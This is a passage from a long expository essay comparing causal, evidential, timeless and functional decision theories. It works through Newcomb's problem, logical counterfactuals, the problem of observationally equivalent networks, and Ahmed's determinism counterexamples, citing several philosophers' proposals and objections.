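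The rule also handles a case from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A trustworthy informant who has simulated both players tells the agent that it and Agent X make the same choice. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant might have noticed that the agent defects too. The informant's comparison then depends on both choices, but neither choice controls the other. If the agent instead studies two programs and proves that their outputs match before either has run, it may treat its own output as determining both. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the reason for the match is irrelevant. On this view, the agent should cooperate if mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only possible outcomes, but cooperating would not change the writing on the paper.

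Drescher doubted that reasoning could be kept separate from looking. Suppose a computer proves a theorem and displays the result. If reading the screen counts as looking, the agent is not allowed to use the theorem to work out what depends on its output, and it will make worse mistakes than before. If reading the screen counts as reasoning, the problem with π arises again. The Predictor could simulate the whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, and deduce that there is a million dollars in the box. The agent could then learn this as a theorem about the universe, without looking.

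Drescher also found the repair circular. The modeller is supposed to use dependence to decide where the arrows go, but in Yudkowsky's reply the arrows determine what depends on what. Drescher also asked why someone who had a general method for working out mathematical counterpossibles would use it only to find arrows, when the agent could ask directly whether there would be a million dollars in the box if its output were "one box". Wei Dai replied that his own proposal, updateless decision theory, does roughly this.

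Yudkowsky conceded that his rule looked "a bit ad-hoc" and said he could only hope it was a special case of something more elegant. He attributed the difficulty to logic itself, which lacks the direction that causation has. An earthquake sets off a burglar alarm and not the reverse, even though each is evidence of the other. In classical logic, however, "if not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" all mean the same thing.

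He thought one related puzzle should remain unsolved. An agent must choose red or green, and learns that a simulation of it, given this same information, chose the wrong colour and died. Whichever colour the agent chooses, it infers that the other was right. The correct colour is a background fact that the agent cannot influence, but its belief about it changes with each option it considers. Drescher answered that the two colours are equally bad given what the agent knows, so it may as well toss a coin.

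### Two networks with the same probabilities

One might hope to read the direction of an arrow off the agent's probabilities. Suppose the Predictor runs a simplified version of the agent's procedure, and an observer has these probabilities for the two outputs:

| | Predictor's output: one box | Predictor's output: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's output: one box | 0.5994 | 0.0006 |
| Agent's output: both boxes | 0.0004 | 0.3996 |

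The network for a Predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 produces this table, with an arrow from the agent's output and a 60% chance that this output is "one box". But so does a network with the arrow reversed. That network starts with a 59.98% chance that the Predictor's output is "one box". It then gives the agent's output a 99.93% chance of being "one box" if the Predictor's is, and a 0.15% chance if not. This works for any two variables, because

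p(A) × p(B | A) = p(A and B) = p(B) × p(A | B)

Statisticians call such networks observationally equivalent because no amount of observation can tell them apart, but they lead to different decisions. If the arrow points to the Predictor's output, setting the agent's output to "one box" is worth $999,000 and setting it to "both boxes" is worth $2,000. If the arrow is reversed, the chance of a full box stays at 59.98% whatever the agent does, so one box is worth $599,800 and both boxes are worth $600,800.

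We can settle which way the arrow runs between rain and wet pavements by pouring water on a pavement and seeing that this doesn't make it rain. Nobody can run a similar experiment on arithmetic. Rewiring a calculator to show 669168 for 678 × 987 changes the display but not the product. Time order doesn't help either, because mathematical facts don't happen at particular times.

### Setting variables one at a time

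In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015), the philosopher James Woodward requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning that it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting all the others to any of theirs. This excludes, for example, a model with one variable for a person's height in inches and another for the same height in centimetres. Nobody could set the first to 70 and the second to 150, and an arrow between them would misrepresent a definition as a cause.

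Under Woodward's requirement, variables cannot be set to mathematically impossible values. This is a problem for computation nodes, because each has only one possible value. A defender of TDT could weaken the requirement by counting a combination of values as possible if the agent has not yet ruled it out. The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 and the product 50 × 101 would still fail for anyone who knows Gauss's argument, which fits Yudkowsky's decision to give them a single node. The agent's output and a remote digit of π would pass, because the agent has not ruled out any combination of their values.

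The weaker requirement also supports Yudkowsky's treatment of Drescher's problem. The statement "exactly one of these is true" cannot vary once the output and the digit are fixed, so it should not have a node beside them. The contents of box B can still vary, because a thief could empty it, so the network should include a physical node for the box. This gives a reason for Yudkowsky's rule other than getting the right answer about π. But the requirement only determines which variables may appear together, not the direction of an arrow between two outputs that are related without being equivalent, such as the agent's and that of the Predictor's simplified model.

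### Reading direction from independence

Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that relations among three or more facts can determine an arrow's direction when the relation between two facts cannot. He thinks some mathematical facts cause others in a real, one-way sense. For example, he thinks a particular arithmetical fact causes the fact that a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart in exactly two cases (3 and 5, and 25 and 27). He proposes defining this relation by conditional independence, meaning which facts screen off which others.

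Within a single season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once we know the pavement is wet. Two mathematical facts can likewise be independent until we learn a third. If the third fact is also correlated with each of the other two separately, this pattern fits only a network in which arrows from both point to the third.

Drescher's problem is a test case. Before looking at the box, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the output "one box" and 0.1 to a zero digit, and treats the two as independent. Box B is then full with probability 0.9 if the output is "one box" and 0.1 if it is "both boxes", and with probability 0.4 if the digit is zero and 0.6 if it is not. The box's contents are therefore correlated with both the output and the digit, but the output and the digit are independent of each other until the agent sees the box. The only simple network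 that fits has arrows from the output and the digit into the box, as Yudkowsky wanted.

But if the agent is evenly split between its options, the box is full with probability 0.5 whether or not the digit is zero, so the digit and the box are independent too. Another network fits equally well, with arrows from the box and the digit into the agent's output. In that network, setting the output does not affect whether the box is full, so the agent takes both boxes. The direction of an arrow in mathematics should not depend on whether an agent is 50% or 60% confident about its own choice.

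Hebbar acknowledges that several networks can share the same probabilities and calls this the biggest obstacle to his proposal. He expects real networks to contain enough variables to settle most cases. In this example, a fact about the agent's character that moved its estimate away from 50% would bring back the missing correlation. He also says that the rules of conditional independence are the only part of causality he cares about. Someone who thinks causal claims describe what would change under an intervention will regard equivalent networks as rival hypotheses, even if no further variable can distinguish them.

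### Going back to an earlier state of knowledge

Conditional independence also cannot justify the arrows when the agent knows too much, because facts with a probability of 0 or 1 are all independent of one another. The agent then has to recover a state of mind in which it knew how the facts were related but not whether they were true.

Hebbar suggests doing this with a logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical statements change from day to day as it learns. To find out how A and B are related, one would take the prices from a day before either statement's price had settled and use them to check which statements screen off which. A system that kept a record of its reasoning might instead erase particular arguments, though Hebbar does not have a specific proposal for how to do this.

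The method needs a day on which the inductor has noticed the relation but has not yet worked out the facts, and such a day may not exist. Suppose the agent's twin runs the same program in a heavily disguised form. At first, the inductor sees no connection between the two programs and treats their outputs as independent. It then runs the agent's program and learns the output, and only later proves that the two programs are the same. There is no day on which it is sure that the outputs match but unsure what they are, so the method draws no arrow, and the agent defects against an exact copy of itself. If the inductor had found the proof before running the program, the agent would have cooperated.

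Even when suitable days exist, different days may give different results. An inductor's beliefs could treat A and B as correlated on the tenth day, and on the hundredth treat a third fact as screening them off from each other. Hebbar's proposal does not include a rule for choosing the day.

### Proofs with a part in common

Another of Hebbar's suggestions does not require ignorance. In computer science, the Kolmogorov complexity K(X) of a string of symbols X is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings have something in common if one program can print both more economically than two separate programs could. Their algorithmic mutual information measures the saving:

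K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. Two mathematical facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving one helps prove the other. For example, if the shortest proof of A has 1,000 lines, of B 800, and of both together 1,200, the proofs share 600 lines. Because people are often confident in mathematical claims without a proof, he would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it.

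This measure works even when the agent knows all the facts involved, so the agent doesn't have to forget any of them. A commenter pointed out that it can detect only positive dependence. A proof of A followed by a proof of B is already a proof of both, so knowing A can never make B harder to prove. But learning one fact can make another less likely. For an agent that has seen the full box in Drescher's problem, "my output is 'one box'" does this to "the digit is zero", and a saving in proof length can't represent that.

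This definition has two more problems. The 600 shared lines belong equally to both proofs, so the measure can't determine which way an arrow between two facts should point. The direction must again come from patterns among three or more facts. Also, a statement that the agent produces an output it rejects is false, so it has no proof to measure.

Hebbar's working procedure combines these ideas. The modeller writes down an intuitive guess at the network, checks whether the facts have the independences it implies, and revises it if they do not. A modeller who already knows too much to check this directly uses an earlier state of knowledge or the overlap between arguments instead. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would not need the initial guess.

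### Cicadas and the number 13

Philosophers of mathematics face the same problem when they ask how a mathematical fact can explain a physical one. Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years. A common explanation is that 13 is prime, so predators with shorter life cycles rarely coincide with them. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley analyse this explanation using structural equations, which are assignments like those in Pearl's networks. They ask what would have happened to the cicadas if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6.

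Changing that fact alone would bring back the explosion, so they change how multiplication behaves and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic fixed as they can. The change in the mathematics then changes the biology. If 13 had the factors 2 and 6, predators with cycles of 2 or 6 years would meet every emergence, and a 13-year cycle would lose its advantage.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's model, like Yudkowsky's, places a mathematical variable upstream of physical ones. A computation node in Yudkowsky's model represents an output that somebody has yet to work out, but Baron, Colyvan and Ripley do not rely on anyone's ignorance, since everyone involved is certain that 13 is prime. An agent that had already predicted its own choice could therefore use their method to consider the alternatives.

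The method still needs someone to choose what stays fixed. Biologists already have an explanation for the cicadas, so the modeller can choose the alteration that reproduces it. An agent facing a Predictor that runs a simplified model of it has no accepted explanation to reproduce. The agent could change its own output and hold the simplified model's output fixed, or change both, and whether it takes one box or two depends on which it does.

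### Supposing that one is a different agent

Schwarz asks why anyone should suppose something impossible. He suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem" instead of "FDT outputs A in this problem". There could be agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT, so this supposition is contingent. No contradiction follows from it, and the agent's probabilities can stay coherent.

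In Newcomb's problem, taking one box can still be the better choice under the supposition. If the agent were the kind that takes one box, the Predictor would have examined an agent of that kind and filled box B. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a similar account, in which changing the present decision means changing the agent's past self and therefore the Predictor's response to it.

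To get this result, the agent must suppose that it was already different before the Predictor examined it. If it imagines becoming a one-boxer only at the moment of choice, the prediction stays the same, as it does when an agent imagines running a replacement program. But in the gum problem, the supposed difference must not start too early. People who avoid gum mostly lack the gene, so an agent that imagined having been a gum avoider from birth might conclude that it would have lacked the gene too. TDT's network makes the same cut in both problems because the output has no parents, whereas under Schwarz's proposal the modeller has to decide case by case how much of the past to change.

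Schwarz's proposal does better than FDT in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Under Schwarz's proposal, the man supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who stays childless. His father's choice does not change under this supposition, so he can avoid the misery. One commenter argued that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor followed FDT, and Schwarz replied that his cases allow for some unreliability.

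The same restriction also stops the agent from cooperating with a twin, because supposing that one is the kind of agent who cooperates changes nothing about the agent in the other room. Schwarz need not count this as a loss, since he thinks defecting is correct. Those who want the twins to cooperate must extend the supposition to the other twin, which requires finding out which other processes run the same procedure. In the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a related proposal, its defender admits that this is a deep problem but says the proposal did not introduce it, because an FDT agent has to solve it too.

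One contingent supposition that covers both twins is that the engineer who built them gave them both a different program, but this works only if the twins have a common origin. If two engineers had independently written the same program, supposing that the agent's own engineer had written something else would leave the other twin unchanged. To change both acts with one supposition, the agent would have to suppose that the twins' shared program has a different output, which is the counterpossible that Schwarz wanted to avoid.

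## Judging which network matches physical reality

Two networks with different arrows can share the same probabilities, and nobody can experiment on arithmetic to tell them apart. Comparing the rival networks for Newcomb's problem therefore requires other grounds. Yudkowsky claims that networks with computation nodes are "more true in the sense of better representing physical reality" than those causal theorists use. He could mean that these networks predict observations better, that they describe physical causes more accurately, or that agents should use them when choosing.

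A network can predict events well and still be wrong about their causes. Roosters crow shortly before dawn, so a network with an arrow from the crowing to the sunrise would predict the sunrise quite well. But the crowing doesn't cause the sunrise, and someone who used this network to make decisions might silence the rooster to delay the sunrise.

### What the computation node records

The strongest argument for computation nodes is that they improve prediction. An observer who has inspected both calculators, or both Andy and his simulation, needs such a node to avoid expecting mismatched results. But this is not an objection to CDT, because a CDT agent can use the node for prediction and still intervene on its own act.

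The node works less well as a description of physical causes, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it is one. He tells readers who want objective reality to look at Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to represent interactions between particles. He adds that fundamental physics contains no calculators either, yet a network with a calculator node makes good predictions. Engineers likewise predict how an aeroplane will fly from airflow and drag, without referring to atoms.

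A causal theorist can reply that airflow is made of atoms, whereas the product of 678 and 987 is not made of anything. Someone with unlimited computing power could replace the airflow with a description of the atoms, but would delete the node for the product, because they would know its value. That node represents something the modeller has not yet worked out. If an agent should consider only what its act physically brings about, it has no reason to follow the arrows out of such a node when choosing.

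### Randomised trials and the causes of decisions

Yudkowsky argues that an agent's network should show its decision as having causes, because decisions do have them. His evidence is that clinical researchers assign patients to treatments by tossing coins instead of letting doctors decide.

Yudkowsky argues that a coin is suitable for assigning patients to treatments if the causes of the toss have no other connection to the patients' health. An even split between heads and tails isn't enough, because a rigged coin that strictly alternated would also have one. The toss doesn't have to be unpredictable, since a physicist with good enough software might predict it. A computer's pseudo-random numbers can therefore meet the condition even though a deterministic program produces them. Yudkowsky says that the coin "Markovizes" the experiment rather than really randomising it, meaning that it makes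 the Markov condition hold.

To see why a coin is better than a doctor's judgement, researchers must treat the judgement as having causes. Yudkowsky concludes that agents should model their own decisions the same way.

Causal theorists can accept all of this. They delete the arrows into an act to isolate its effects, which does not imply that the act has no causes. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, the coin physically breaks the link between the patient's condition and the treatment, and then causes the treatment itself. Yudkowsky himself says that a node without parents can still have causes, and adds that when someone wets a pavement as an experiment, the experimenter causes the wetness.

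The trials therefore give CDT some support. Researchers go to great trouble to find out what would happen if something unconnected to the patient's condition determined the treatment, and CDT evaluates acts by the same kind of question. Yudkowsky's argument still shows that an agent can't predict its own decision without knowing what influences it.

### Bob's thousand games

Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist named Bob who has watched the Predictor play a thousand games. Bob attributes the Predictor's success to the players' states of mind. Whenever he sees a player take only box B, he correctly expects the box to contain a million dollars.

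Then Bob plays the game himself. To evaluate taking one box, he deletes the arrow into his act and concludes that he would get nothing, because the Predictor knows that he is a causal theorist and has left box B empty. Bob's network has passed a thousand tests, but he uses a different one for his own choice, and Yudkowsky asks why he thinks he is a special case.

Bob can answer that he treats everyone alike. If he sees Carol take both boxes and leave with $1,000, he will say that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only box B. He uses one network for all the players, including himself. He conditions in it to predict what people will get and intervenes to evaluate what they did.

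Yudkowsky's objection does succeed against a Bob who confuses these two operations, like the CDT agent who lost $100 by betting that box B was full.

Yudkowsky also objects more generally that interventions require someone outside the network to make them. A network of the whole universe would include every experimenter, so nobody would be outside it to intervene. He prefers a representation with no boundary between the agent and the rest of nature, because brains are made of matter.

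This preference does not clearly favour TDT. A TDT agent also sets a node to values that the node will not take. In a complete model of the universe, the output of the agent's computation would be just as settled as the agent's act.

### Trying the other option once

Yudkowsky proposes testing each theory's predictions by having agents try the option they normally reject, "just one time for curiosity". Suppose an EDT agent in the gum problem lacks the gene and avoids gum. Suppose also that abscesses are painful but not fatal, and that each day brings a separate chance of getting one. The agent expects that if it chews gum, it will get abscesses at the high rate found among people who chew. If it chewed for a few months, it would instead get them at the low rate found among people who chew and lack the gene.

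A CDT agent who normally takes both boxes predicts that it would get nothing by taking only box B. If it decides to try this once, the Predictor foresees the decision and the agent finds a million dollars. To avoid a failed prediction, the agent has to revise its forecasts before the experiment and expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. Yudkowsky observes that we would not let physicists swap their predictions for a rival theory's just because someone had announced an unusual experiment. A TDT agent can keep its predictions because it already expected to find a million dollars if it took only box B.

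He also offers a reply that the causal theorist could make. Suppose some force that the Predictor could not foresee presses the button for "only box B" on behalf of an agent who would have taken both. Box B is empty, so the agent gets nothing, as CDT predicted. If the same force makes a one-boxer take both boxes, they get $1,001,000.

The clinical trials strengthen this reply. An agent that becomes curious enough to try one box was already in a different state of mind when the Predictor examined it, so the experiment changes both the act and the prediction. This resembles a drug trial in which the patients choose their own treatment. To test the act alone, researchers would assign players to one box or two with a coin flip that the Predictor could not foresee. Box B would then be full about equally often in both groups, so two-boxers would average about $1,000 more.

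A TDT network predicts the same result for this trial, because it too has an act node with no arrow to box B. A causal network that includes the earlier state of mind can also predict what happens when a curious agent changes its mind in time for the Predictor to notice. The two sides can therefore agree about the outcome of both experiments and still disagree about which one is more like making a decision. Yudkowsky accepts that observation cannot refute EDT, CDT or TDT, since each can correctly predict the result of the option an agent takes, and they differ only about the options it does not take.

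### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the dispute between EDT and CDT is mostly about which network matches physical reality. Conditioning on an event differs from conditioning on an action to bring that event about. They propose that everyone should use the evidential formula, and that the two sides disagree about whether the agent should condition on the event or on the action.

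The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the idea in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. Suppose people who worry about their health tend to take a certain substance. In everyday life, taking it is evidence that someone worries. In an experiment, the treatment group takes it because the researchers pay them to, so taking it is not evidence of worry. The payment is an error term independent of the ordinary cause, which is worry.

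In the gum problem, an agent that conditions on "I chew" gets EDT's usual advice to abstain, while one that conditions on "I intervene to make myself chew" gets CDT's advice to chew. On this view, defenders of EDT and CDT share a standard of rational choice but disagree on the factual question of whether the agent's choice is independent of the other causes in the network.

This makes CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem harder to defend, because the Predictor's record is strong evidence that players' choices are not interventions. But an agent that has read the research on gum may have good reason to think that its deliberation is independent of its genes. The same agent could then chew gum and take one box, as TDT recommends, without adding a computation node to its network. A causal theorist can reply that an agent may use interventions to define an act's effects without believing that its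 own choice is an intervention.

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock revisits Glymour and Meek's proposal that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions and extends their analysis to "exotic" situations involving crystal balls and time travellers. He sees causal models more as a way to state the structure of a problem and exactly what one is asking about it than as a source of verdicts.

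An agent may also be unsure whether it is intervening. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that Glymour and Meek's advice is not general enough for such agents and overlooks the different ways an agent can fail to intervene.

A rough calculation shows how much a little doubt can matter. Let d be the agent's probability that it is not intervening, and average EDT's and CDT's earlier figures for the risk of death in the gum problem, with weights d and 1 − d:

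risk if the agent chews = d × 0.809 + (1 − d) × 0.485
risk if it abstains = d × 0.198 + (1 − d) × 0.55

Abstaining has the lower risk once d exceeds about 10%. With a 99% accurate Predictor, the same kind of average is better for taking one box once d exceeds about 0.1%, so an agent could be 99.8% sure that it was intervening and still take one box. These averages are only a guide, because the act may itself be evidence about whether the agent intervened. Stern argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails, and he generalises his own interventionist theory instead.

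### Two games in one story

Both sides may be right, but about different problems. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two-box story describes two incompatible games. They use only two variables, the agent's choice y and the prediction g, and name the players Fearful and Realist.

Fearful's game uses the factorisation

p(y, g) = p(y) × p(g | y)

Fearful sets p(y), the probability of each choice, and the Predictor sets p(g | y), its accuracy for each choice. If the Predictor is accurate, Fearful does best by taking one box.

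Realist's game uses the other factorisation:

p(y, g) = p(g) × p(y | g)

Here the Predictor sets p(g). Realist sets p(y | g), which must be the same for every prediction g because the prediction is hidden. Realist does best by taking both boxes.

Both players maximise expected utility, so Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between that principle and dominance. The paradox comes from trying to play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, and the agent takes one box with probability 3/4. The joint probabilities are then:

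| | Predicts one box | Predicts both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.7425 | 0.0075 |
| Takes both | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |

The agent takes one box in 0.7425/0.745, or 99.7%, of the games where the Predictor predicted one box, and in only 0.0075/0.255, or 2.9%, of the others. In Realist's game these percentages must be equal. But then the Predictor could not be 99% accurate for both choices, because it would predict one box with the same probability q whatever the agent did, and would be right about a fraction q of one-boxers and 1 − q of two-boxers. The contradiction disappears only if the agent is certain to make one particular choice.

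Wolpert and Benford conclude that the Predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because the games conflict at almost any accuracy above one half. They add that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice. However, accuracy does affect what Fearful should do, since Fearful too should take both boxes if the Predictor is no better than a coin toss.

They also say that their solution needs no concept of causation. But the two factorisations are observationally equivalent, so the factorisations alone cannot distinguish the games. The games differ in what the agent can set while something else stays fixed, and causal theorists would call that a causal assumption.

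A network with only two variables also cannot include a common parent of the choice and the prediction, such as Spohn's decision situation or Yudkowsky's computation node. Adding one gives a single network in which the choice and the prediction are correlated and neither causes the other. In the published version, Wolpert and Benford (2013) say that the probabilistic structure is open to two conflicting interpretations. An agent facing the boxes still has to decide which interpretation fits its situation.

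### Imagining a contradiction

A CDT agent in Andy's position considers taking one box while a simulation of him takes both. Yudkowsky objects that the two run the same computation, so this is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune. He proposes that no agent should evaluate an option by imagining a world it can see is contradictory.

TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds, but Yudkowsky defends this on the grounds that they do not yet know which worlds are impossible. He thinks this defence holds even if an agent can guess its decision, as long as it allows the slightest chance that more thought will change its mind. The defence fails once the agent has proved what its output is.

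A causal theorist can deny that CDT involves a contradiction. An engineer can imagine the Neptunian calculator showing 669168 because of a loose wire, without imagining any change in arithmetic. Intervening on Andy's act similarly means imagining a world in which something makes his hand depart from the output of his computation. Yudkowsky's rule covers only "faithful, reliable" instantiations of a computation, so it does not cover Andy's hand in that world.

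This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it may not satisfy someone who is trying to decide. Andy wants to know what to conclude from his deliberation, and it is not obvious why he should consider a world in which his hand's movement does not depend on that conclusion.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Determinism makes the causal theorist's position harder. If the past and the laws of nature together fix everything, an unexplained slip of the hand cannot happen. Any world where the agent acts differently must have a different past, have different laws, or be impossible.

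The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a series of objections to CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent named Suzie must choose between two bets. Ahmed assumes soft determinism, the view that she chooses freely even though the distant past and the laws of nature together determine her choice.

Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world determined that she would now take Bet 2. The payoffs could be as follows:

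| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the distant past, which she cannot affect, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Ahmed concludes that CDT "stands refuted", because it recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

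This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but no Predictor whom a causal theorist could accuse of rewarding irrationality. TDT can recommend Bet 2 because the past determines which computation Suzie runs, and the output of that computation determines which bet the past leads to. If she sets the output to "Bet 2" and leaves the past and the laws alone, P is true. TDT still has to imagine something impossible, but the impossibility is mathematical rather than historical or physical.

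Another of Ahmed's cases is a bet on the laws of nature. In Adam Elga's version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. An agent whose evidence favours D can raise her hand to endorse it or keep her hand down to deny it. If she cares only about being right, she should endorse it.

The standard theory of counterfactuals can lead CDT to recommend the opposite. On David Lewis's version, if an agent in a deterministic world had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and the laws would have been slightly different. Suppose being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, and assume that if D is false, it would be false whatever she did:

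| Actual situation | Value of endorsing | Value of denying |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, denying D is worth 1 because D would have been false if she had denied it. In the second row, endorsing D is worth 0 because D would have been false if she had endorsed it. The options differ only in the third row, where denying is better. CDT therefore recommends denying D even if she is 99% sure it is true.

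McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, attributes such counterexamples to the standard theory's choice between a violated law and a different past. Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, describes the difficulty in terms of control. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems that she should hold both fixed. But together they entail what she will do, so holding both fixed leaves nothing to vary.

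Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that CDT can avoid his counterexample only through a change that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody chooses freely in a deterministic world. Causal theorists have looked for alternatives, one of which is to let the past vary. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz cites Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if we had acted differently. A version of CDT based on such conditionals gives the advice Ahmed wants, though he objects to relying on a dependence that is not causal.

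*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two ways to keep the laws fixed. The first adds impossible worlds to the standard theory of counterfactuals, so an agent can consider acting differently under the same past and the same laws. The value of endorsing D in the second row then becomes 1 and the value of denying it in the first becomes 0, so CDT recommends endorsing D whenever it is more likely true than false. The second redescribes the bet with rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every imagined situation, so the bet is still about the actual laws.

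Causal theorists who adopt the first repair can no longer object to TDT merely because its agents consider impossible worlds, though they can still object to which ones those agents consider.

Elga argues that the trouble affects any theory, including Lewis's, that evaluates an option by supposing that one takes it. He argues that no such theory can recommend both D in the simple bet and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by emphasising that laws act as predictors of the agent's choice, and that an option's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose it.

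Ahmed's cases challenge the assumption that an agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot affect. They do not show that CDT's network misdescribes physical causes, since everyone agrees that Suzie's bet has no effect on the past.

### Changing an outcome and determining it

Martin Gardner devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The agent receives a million dollars if the number is prime, but cannot test whether it is. The Predictor chose a prime only if it foresaw that the agent would take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime.

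Yudkowsky agrees, but says that an agent cannot change its own decision either. If the agent is deterministic, its decision was as fixed as the number, yet nobody concludes that deciding is pointless. He would say that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them.

He contrasts this with a world in which decisions would make no difference. An alien author writes a novel and re-enacts it with living people, while hidden machines push events back on course whenever someone departs from the plot. Our world has no such machines, so a fixed future can still depend on what people decide.

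*Can you control the past?* makes a similar claim about two perfect software twins who receive the same inputs. When one writes a word on a whiteboard, the other writes the same word with no delay, even if they are light-years apart. The essay describes this as a kind of "control" without causal contact, and calls the idea wild and disorienting.

Causal theorists think that this confuses producing an outcome with being a sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, it is more likely to land heads again, but the first toss does not affect the second. A defender of TDT can agree about the coin, whose bias is a common cause like the gene in the gum problem. On this view, the twins' case is different because they share the thing the agent is deciding.

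Calling a theory "causal" does not settle which network matches physical reality. Brian Hedden argues that CDT's guiding idea is to choose an option that would have a good outcome if one took it, and he suggests renaming it counterfactual decision theory. J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the new name is unnecessary. Yudkowsky notes that if any theory that uses causal language counts as a causal decision theory, then TDT is one too. CDT and TDT would then disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice.

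Some recent arguments for CDT do not rely on verdicts about particular cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Bacon (2022) shows that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which he takes to be the basic guide to action, and Michael Nielsen (2024) shows that only CDT respects the value of information. Nielsen's result is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue against EDT on the ground that a rational agent should not expect to be worse off for learning something.

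### Being accurate and being rich

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that agents who imagine their options as TDT prescribes will win in problems like Newcomb's. Since nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently, he recommends imagining those outcomes in whichever way brings the best rewards. He also argues that an evidential or causal agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent in a large class of these problems.

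This argument does not support the claim that TDT's network is more accurate, whatever its merits as a guide to choice. EDT agents, TDT agents and Spohn's agents all take one box and leave with a million dollars. So does a player who avoids transparent boxes out of superstition, provided the Predictor knows about the superstition. TDT and Spohn use different networks, and EDT does not need a causal network at all. We cannot tell from the agents' winnings which network is correct, because the Predictor rewards the choice it foresees regardless of the reasons for it.

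This also weakens the comparison with an eccentric who pays people to believe that the sky is green. A person must hold a false belief to collect that reward, whereas one-boxers can have true beliefs about everything in the problem, including the fact that their act does not physically affect the box.

The causal theorist's better reply is still that an agent can be right to take both boxes even if it should have become a one-boxer beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conditional rationality, because it takes the agent's circumstances as given, including any that result from past mistakes. Similarly, someone who neglected to buy a cheap ticket in advance may be right to pay full price at the station.
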